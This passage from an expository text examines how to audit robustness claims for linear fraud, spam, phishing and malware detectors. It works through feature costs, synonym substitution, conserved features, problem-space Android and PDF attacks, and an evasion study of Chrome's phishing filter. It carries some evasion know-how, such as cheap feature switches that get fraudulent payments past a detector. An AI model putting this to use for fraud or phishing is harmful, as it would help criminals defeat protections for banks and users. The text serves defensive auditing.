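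Failed attempts cost money too. Kireev and colleagues let the attacker test altered inputs for free before sending one, whereas Lunghi and colleagues' fraudster learns only from real payments, and a rejection can mean losing the card. In Lunghi and colleagues' random forest test with full control, 15% of the first 300 attempts succeeded. If each of the 255 failures lost a $20 card, they would cost $5,100, or about $113 per success. A fraudster stealing $50 at a time would lose money while learning, although the success rate later rises.

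None of the other four attack studies reports how much money the attacker steals, and success rates alone can make the detector that loses more money look better. Suppose two detectors face the same ten frauds, nine for $50 and one for $5,000. If the first detector misses only the nine small frauds, the attacker succeeds 90% of the time and steals $450. If the second misses only the large one, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time and steals $5,000.

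The auditor should add up the amounts of all frauds that get through, including those the detector would have missed without an attack, and compare detectors at the same false positive rate. A fraudster who spends $20.30 on a $200 fraud makes a profit of $179.70, but the auditor should count the full $200 stolen.

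## Checking a budget against what attackers can and do change

Suppose a vendor tells a bank that its linear fraud detector is "robust within radius 0.4". The bank can check the arithmetic in minutes by comparing the scores of known frauds with 0.4 times the dual norm of the weights. Finding out whether that radius matches the changes fraudsters can and do make takes much longer. Real evasions may fall outside the radius, where the claim offers no protection. The radius may also include changes that nobody could make, and training against those can reduce accuracy without preventing any real evasion.

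### Auditing one radius

An auditor can begin by recording, for each feature, who controls it, in which direction and how far it can move, what the move costs, and which other features move with it. The table does this for an invented detector of fraudulent card payments, using hypothetical weights and prices.

| Feature | Weight | Who controls it | Direction and limits | Price | Moves together with |
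|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, per $200 | 0.5 | Fraudster | Down, not below zero | $200 of lost takings per unit | None of the others |
| Risky device type (0 or 1) | 1.2 | Fraudster | From 1 to 0 | $1 | None of the others |
| Free email domain (0 or 1) | 0.8 | Fraudster | From 1 to 0 | $1 | None of the others |
| Account age, per 400 days | −0.5 | Fraudster, by using another account | Up | $60 | Possibly the email domain |
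| Merchant's recent fraud rate, standardised | 1.0 | The merchant's other customers | Fixed for this merchant | None | None of the others |

A fraudulent $400 payment gets a score of 2. The weights have an ℓ1 norm of 4, so the smallest ℓ∞ change that evades the detector is 2/4 = 0.5, and the vendor's claim is true for this payment. But the fraudster can switch the device type and the email domain for $2, a change with an ℓ∞ size of 1, far outside the ball. The switch lowers the score by 2, and the payment goes through.

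The worst change inside the ball lowers the score by 1.6, but three quarters of that drop comes from changes the fraudster can't make: 40% of a device switch, 40% of an email switch and a fall in the merchant's fraud rate. The other changes, stealing $80 less and using an account that is 160 days older, together lower the score by 0.4. The easiest real evasion falls outside the budget.

The auditor learns more from comparing 0.4 with 1.6 than from measuring what share of the ball's volume corresponds to real payments. A single yes-or-no feature makes that share zero, because real payments take only the values 0 and 1 for that feature and almost every point in the ball has a value in between.

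To count the observed evasions that fall inside the ball, the auditor needs each input before and after the attacker changed it. A bank can look for rejected payments followed by a successful attempt that appears to come from the same person. Suppose it finds 20 such pairs. In 12 the fraudster changed the device type or email domain, in 5 the amount fell by more than $80, and in 3 only the amount changed, by $80 or less. The ball then covers 3 of 20, or 15%. This figure leaves out fraudsters the bank never identified and those who passed at the first attempt, who leave no rejected payment to compare.

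The prices don't have to be exact. Kireev and colleagues note that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. They also drop the usual requirement that an altered input keep its original meaning, and require only that the change be feasible and affordable. The limits in the table should therefore record what the fraudster can do, even if the resulting payment looks nothing like the original.

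### Swapping one feature for another

Even a budget that weights each feature separately misses word substitution, which spammers use all the time. Replacing "money" with "cash" changes two yes-or-no features, so an ℓ1 budget counts it as two units, although the message keeps its meaning. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) proposes a cost function that accounts for such swaps. Each feature has a set of admissible substitutes, such as synonyms or spellings that differ by a letter or two. If the spammer removes a word and adds one of its substitutes, the cost function treats the original word as still present. Taken literally, the formula assigns the swap a cost of zero.

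In a linear filter, the swap lowers the score by the difference between the two words' weights. If "money" has a weight of 2 and "cash" has a weight of 0.3, replacing "money" with "cash" lowers the score by 1.7. A spammer who can swap freely will use the lowest-weighted word in every set, so the higher weights stop contributing. One remedy is to give all the substitutes the same weight, which Li and Vorobeychik do by merging each set into a single feature that records whether any of its members is present.

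They ran a version of Lowd and Meek's attack using the Enron mail collection and compared how much change evasion required under the two measures. Allowing substitutions significantly reduced the change required, and the gap between the measures grew with the number of substitutes. They conclude that a model based only on distance significantly underestimates the spammer's ability to evade the classifier.

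Substitution also makes it risky to drop features. A word that the builder leaves out has no weight, so the spammer can safely use it in place of any suspicious word with the same meaning. Li and Vorobeychik tested naive Bayes, a linear SVM, an SVM with a curved boundary and a neural network on Enron mail, using between 5 and 1,000 of 3,000 words. When the spammer tried to evade the filter, it tended to take more words to reach the lowest error than in ordinary cross-validation. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) also report a preliminary result that selecting features may make a classifier easier to evade.

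The merged features often did significantly better on Enron than two earlier methods that model filtering as a game, but they did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. Li and Vorobeychik's other method trains a linear filter against a simulated spammer who changes a message only when the smallest change that evades the filter fits the budget. It had much lower error than the alternatives on all three datasets. The simulated spammer was weak in one respect, though, because it made at most 10 queries in these tests, while Lowd and Meek's spammer used thousands.

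Their 2018 follow-up, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, compares the same approach with an SVM that uses an ℓ∞ penalty, which corresponds to an ℓ1 attacker under Xu and colleagues' theorem. The filter trained on the simulated spammer did significantly better. One likely reason is that the penalty prepares the SVM for fractional changes and for changes to legitimate mail, neither of which this spammer makes. The test somewhat favoured the filter trained on the simulated spammer, because it used the same kind of spammer.

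The method is also practical for only dozens of features, although an approximate version based on repeated retraining handles thousands. For a filter with hundreds of thousands of words, a norm penalty may still be the only one of these options that is computationally feasible.

### Features an attack has to keep

A ball can also give the attacker too much freedom, by including changes that would defeat the purpose of the attack. For example, a phishing message that asks its reader to follow a link fails if the link is removed. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call a feature conserved if changing it on its own would break the malicious function. They suggest that links and attachments could be conserved features in spam filtering.

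They tested the idea on four detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost use the file's structure. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses the file's content and metadata, one with real-valued features and one with binary features. All four are SVMs with curved boundaries, so the results apply to linear filters only by analogy.

The test attack, EvadeML, makes real files and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they are still malicious. Tong and colleagues trained each detector against either EvadeML itself or a simulated attacker that changes features directly, with a penalty on the squared ℓ2 size of the change. The penalty does not set a fixed radius, but it treats every feature alike, as a norm ball does. They also trained versions in which the simulated attacker could not change the conserved features. The table gives the share of 100 malicious files for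 which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

| Detector | No defence | Trained on simulated changes | Same, with conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, real-valued | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the two structural detectors, training on simulated changes left a large gap, and holding a handful of conserved features fixed closed most or all of it. SL2013 has only 8 conserved features out of 6,087, and Hidost has 7 out of 961. A plausible explanation is that an unrestricted simulated attacker removes evidence that real malware has to keep, so training on those examples teaches the detector not to rely on that evidence.

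A builder can't find the conserved features just by looking for the best predictors. Tong and colleagues trained a sparse linear SVM that kept 8 of SL2013's features. Only 3 of those were conserved, and the detector was easy to evade. Some features, such as whether a PDF names an author, predict malware well only because its makers are careless, and an attacker who starts paying attention can change them easily.

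Using only the conserved features isn't a good solution either. A detector built on SL2013's 8 conserved features withstood EvadeML every time, but when Tong and colleagues set its threshold to flag 4% of benign files, it still missed 11% of ordinary malware. The conserved features are more useful for restricting what the simulated attacker can change. In a linear filter, the builder can apply this restriction by computing the dual norm from the changeable features alone, so the penalty doesn't discourage weight on features the attacker has to keep.

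### From a list of features to a working file

The experiments with the bounded-weight SVM for Android malware left open whether anyone could build apps to match the altered feature lists. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) built such apps in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, automatically generating thousands of working apps in an average of a few minutes each. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, they showed that an attacker can evade both the linear detector Drebin and its bounded-weight version.

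This shows that evasion is feasible, but it doesn't show that the two detectors are equally weak. Bounded weights may still force the attacker to change more. However, the difficulty of turning a feature list into an app gives an operator very little protection.

Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish feature space, which contains the vectors that the classifier sees, from problem space, which contains the real objects. Extracting features from an app is straightforward, but there is usually no formula for going back. They list four kinds of constraint that an attack on real objects has to meet:

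- The attacker needs transformations that can actually produce the change.
- The altered object has to keep the behaviour that matters, which the attacker can check with tests.
- It has to look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change has to survive any processing that comes before the classifier.

An attack that looks successful in feature space can fail the last constraint. Pierazzi and colleagues give the example of an earlier attack that only adds entries to an app's manifest. Preprocessing could detect and remove unused permissions, leaving the classifier with nearly the original features.

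A transformation in problem space also tends to change features that the attacker wasn't targeting, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose a malicious app scores 1, and the attacker adds a feature with a weight of −0.5. The code that carries it brings in 20 other features, whose weights add up to −0.1. Two such additions, each with different features, lower the score by 1.2 and get the app through. A budget of 10 changed features would exclude this two-step attack because it changes 42.

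Enlarging the ball to include this attack doesn't solve the problem. If the largest weight is 0.5, an ℓ1 ball of radius 42 would allow the attacker to lower the score by 21 points, but the actual attack lowered it by 1.2. Almost any detector would fail such a pessimistic test. This helps explain why Pierazzi and colleagues regard a maximum change in feature space as less relevant to attacks on real objects.

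### Features that constrain each other

Side effects are often predictable because features depend on one another. Tong and colleagues give the example of adding an object to a malicious PDF, which makes the file larger if nothing else changes. An attacker may therefore be unable to add the object and shrink the file at once, even though a norm ball contains that combination.

Many features in payment records are linked in this way. Suppose a card has made 4 payments today for a total of $800, an average of $200. The detector adds 0.3 points to the score per payment, 0.001 per dollar of the total and 0.01 per dollar of the average. If a fraudster makes an extra payment of $50 to lower the average, it falls to $170, which removes 0.3 points. But the extra payment adds 0.3 and the higher total adds 0.05, so the score rises by 0.05.

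When features have a linear relation, the auditor can still calculate the ℓ2 distance exactly by using only the part of the weight vector that lies along changes the relation allows. Suppose the features are online spending, shop spending and their total, all in the same units, with weights (2, 0, −1) and a score of 3. If the auditor ignores the relation, the dual norm is √5 and the smallest evading change is 3/√5, or about 1.34. That change is impossible because it lowers online spending and raises the total while shop spending stays the same. The allowed part of the weight vector is (1, −1, 0), with length √2, so the true distance is 3/√2, or about 2.12. The fraudster evades at this distance by moving 1.5 units of spending from online to shops.

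Relations between features never make the worst case worse, because they only remove options for the attacker. But an auditor who runs an unrestricted attack and then discards the impossible results can badly underestimate the danger, because the search wastes computation on changes that nobody can make. The search has to apply the constraints as it runs, as Zeng and colleagues did by correcting invalid records at every step.

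### Evidence about real attackers

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, as well as the best-documented attack on a widely used linear classifier. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues examined the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which then had over a billion users. The filter was a logistic regression with 2,130 scoring rules. Each rule except the first multiplied a weight by the values of one to four page features. The browser asked Google's servers for a second check only if the final probability was at least 0.5, and otherwise loaded the page.

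Google had disguised the features, but the model ran on users' own computers. Liang and colleagues fully recovered 84.8% of the rules. They then took 100 real phishing pages and altered each one until the filter passed it. Every page passed, whether they added features typical of legitimate pages or removed suspicious ones. The changes were small:

| Kind of feature added | Fewest needed | Average | Most needed |
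|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Page structure | 1 | 2.2 | 6 |
| Words and phrases | 1 | 3.7 | 17 |

Removing at most five features was also enough for every page. One imitation of a bank's login page started with a probability of 0.9986, a log-odds of about 6.6. Adding six phrases reduced the probability to 0.2784, a log-odds of about −1, so each phrase lowered the log-odds by about 1.3 on average.

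A count of changed features would have been a useful budget here. If Google had tested the filter against five well-chosen removals, it would have found the weakness. The distance formula needs some care with this filter, because the filter is linear in the rules but not in the page features, and one feature can appear in rules with positive and negative weights. The experiment used real phishing pages but not real evasions, so it gives an upper limit on the effort a well-informed phisher would have needed but doesn't show whether phishers made that effort.

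Operators' own data suggests that real attackers are less precise than simulated ones. The spammers who padded their Hotmail messages with random words, for example, were using a method that had started to work against them. The fraudster in the payment history described earlier changed the card, then the card and device together, which looks more like trying whatever was available than searching for the smallest change.

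This evidence is fragmentary and comes from very different periods, but it suggests two corrections to a budget defined as a radius. Attackers often make several changes at once when one would be enough, so observed evasions can be much larger than the minimum. They also try repeatedly, so the number of attempts may limit them more than the size of any one change, as with mail rewritten by language models.

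An operator has better evidence than the published literature because it has the rejected attempts, which researchers rarely have. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, only about 40 of more than 1,600 papers on attacks against machine learning in the six years before their paper dealt with malware, and many of those changed only feature vectors.

### The case for a fixed budget

Norm balls still have uses. An input's distance to a linear filter's boundary takes one division to compute, and two teams that use the same features and scaling will get the same number. An audit of prices and constraints takes judgement, and auditors could reasonably disagree about what an old account costs. A vendor could also choose the constraints that make its product look best, which is harder to do with a standard radius.

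Training against a simple simulated attacker can even work better than training against a real attack. For PDFRate with real-valued features, training against the simulated attacker stopped EvadeML every time, while training on EvadeML itself stopped it 96% of the time. The difference was much larger for attacks that neither version had trained against. When Tong and colleagues tried MalGAN, which uses neural networks to choose features to add, most of the detectors trained on EvadeML had 0% robustness. Those trained on simulated changes with conserved features fixed withstood MalGAN in every case.

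They also wrote an attack that exploited a bug in how PDFRate extracts its features. Under this attack, robustness fell to 30% for the real-valued version trained on EvadeML but stayed at 100% for the one trained on simulated changes. A detector trained against one attacker may learn to resist only the changes that attacker makes. Training on the unrealistic changes in a ball as well can then protect it against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

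This strongly supports training with a simple budget, but gives less reason to trust the resulting radius. After the same kind of training, EvadeML evaded SL2013 in 38% of cases and Hidost in 30%. There was also a trade-off with false positives, since the real-valued PDFRate trained on simulated changes detected noticeably less malware when Tong and colleagues allowed it to flag less than 1.5% of benign files. Operators of mail filters often need a far lower rate than that. The robustness figures were measured at each detector's own decision threshold, so part of the improvement may come from the detectors flagging more files.

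Tong and colleagues note that Gilmer and colleagues (2018) question the attack models common in research on image classifiers. It is useful to question them for spam and fraud filters too, because a radius means little until someone can name an attacker it would stop. For the invented fraud detector, it is hard to think of an attacker whom a radius of 0.4 would stop. This fraudster could lower the amount by $80 and use a slightly older account, but couldn't get another device or email address.

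The bank could ask the vendor to report, alongside the radius, the cost of the cheapest evasion that stays within the table of limits. For the $400 payment, that cost is $2. The bank can compare it with the $400 at stake. It can also compare it with the same figure for a competing detector that uses different features, even though a radius of 0.4 would mean something different for that detector.
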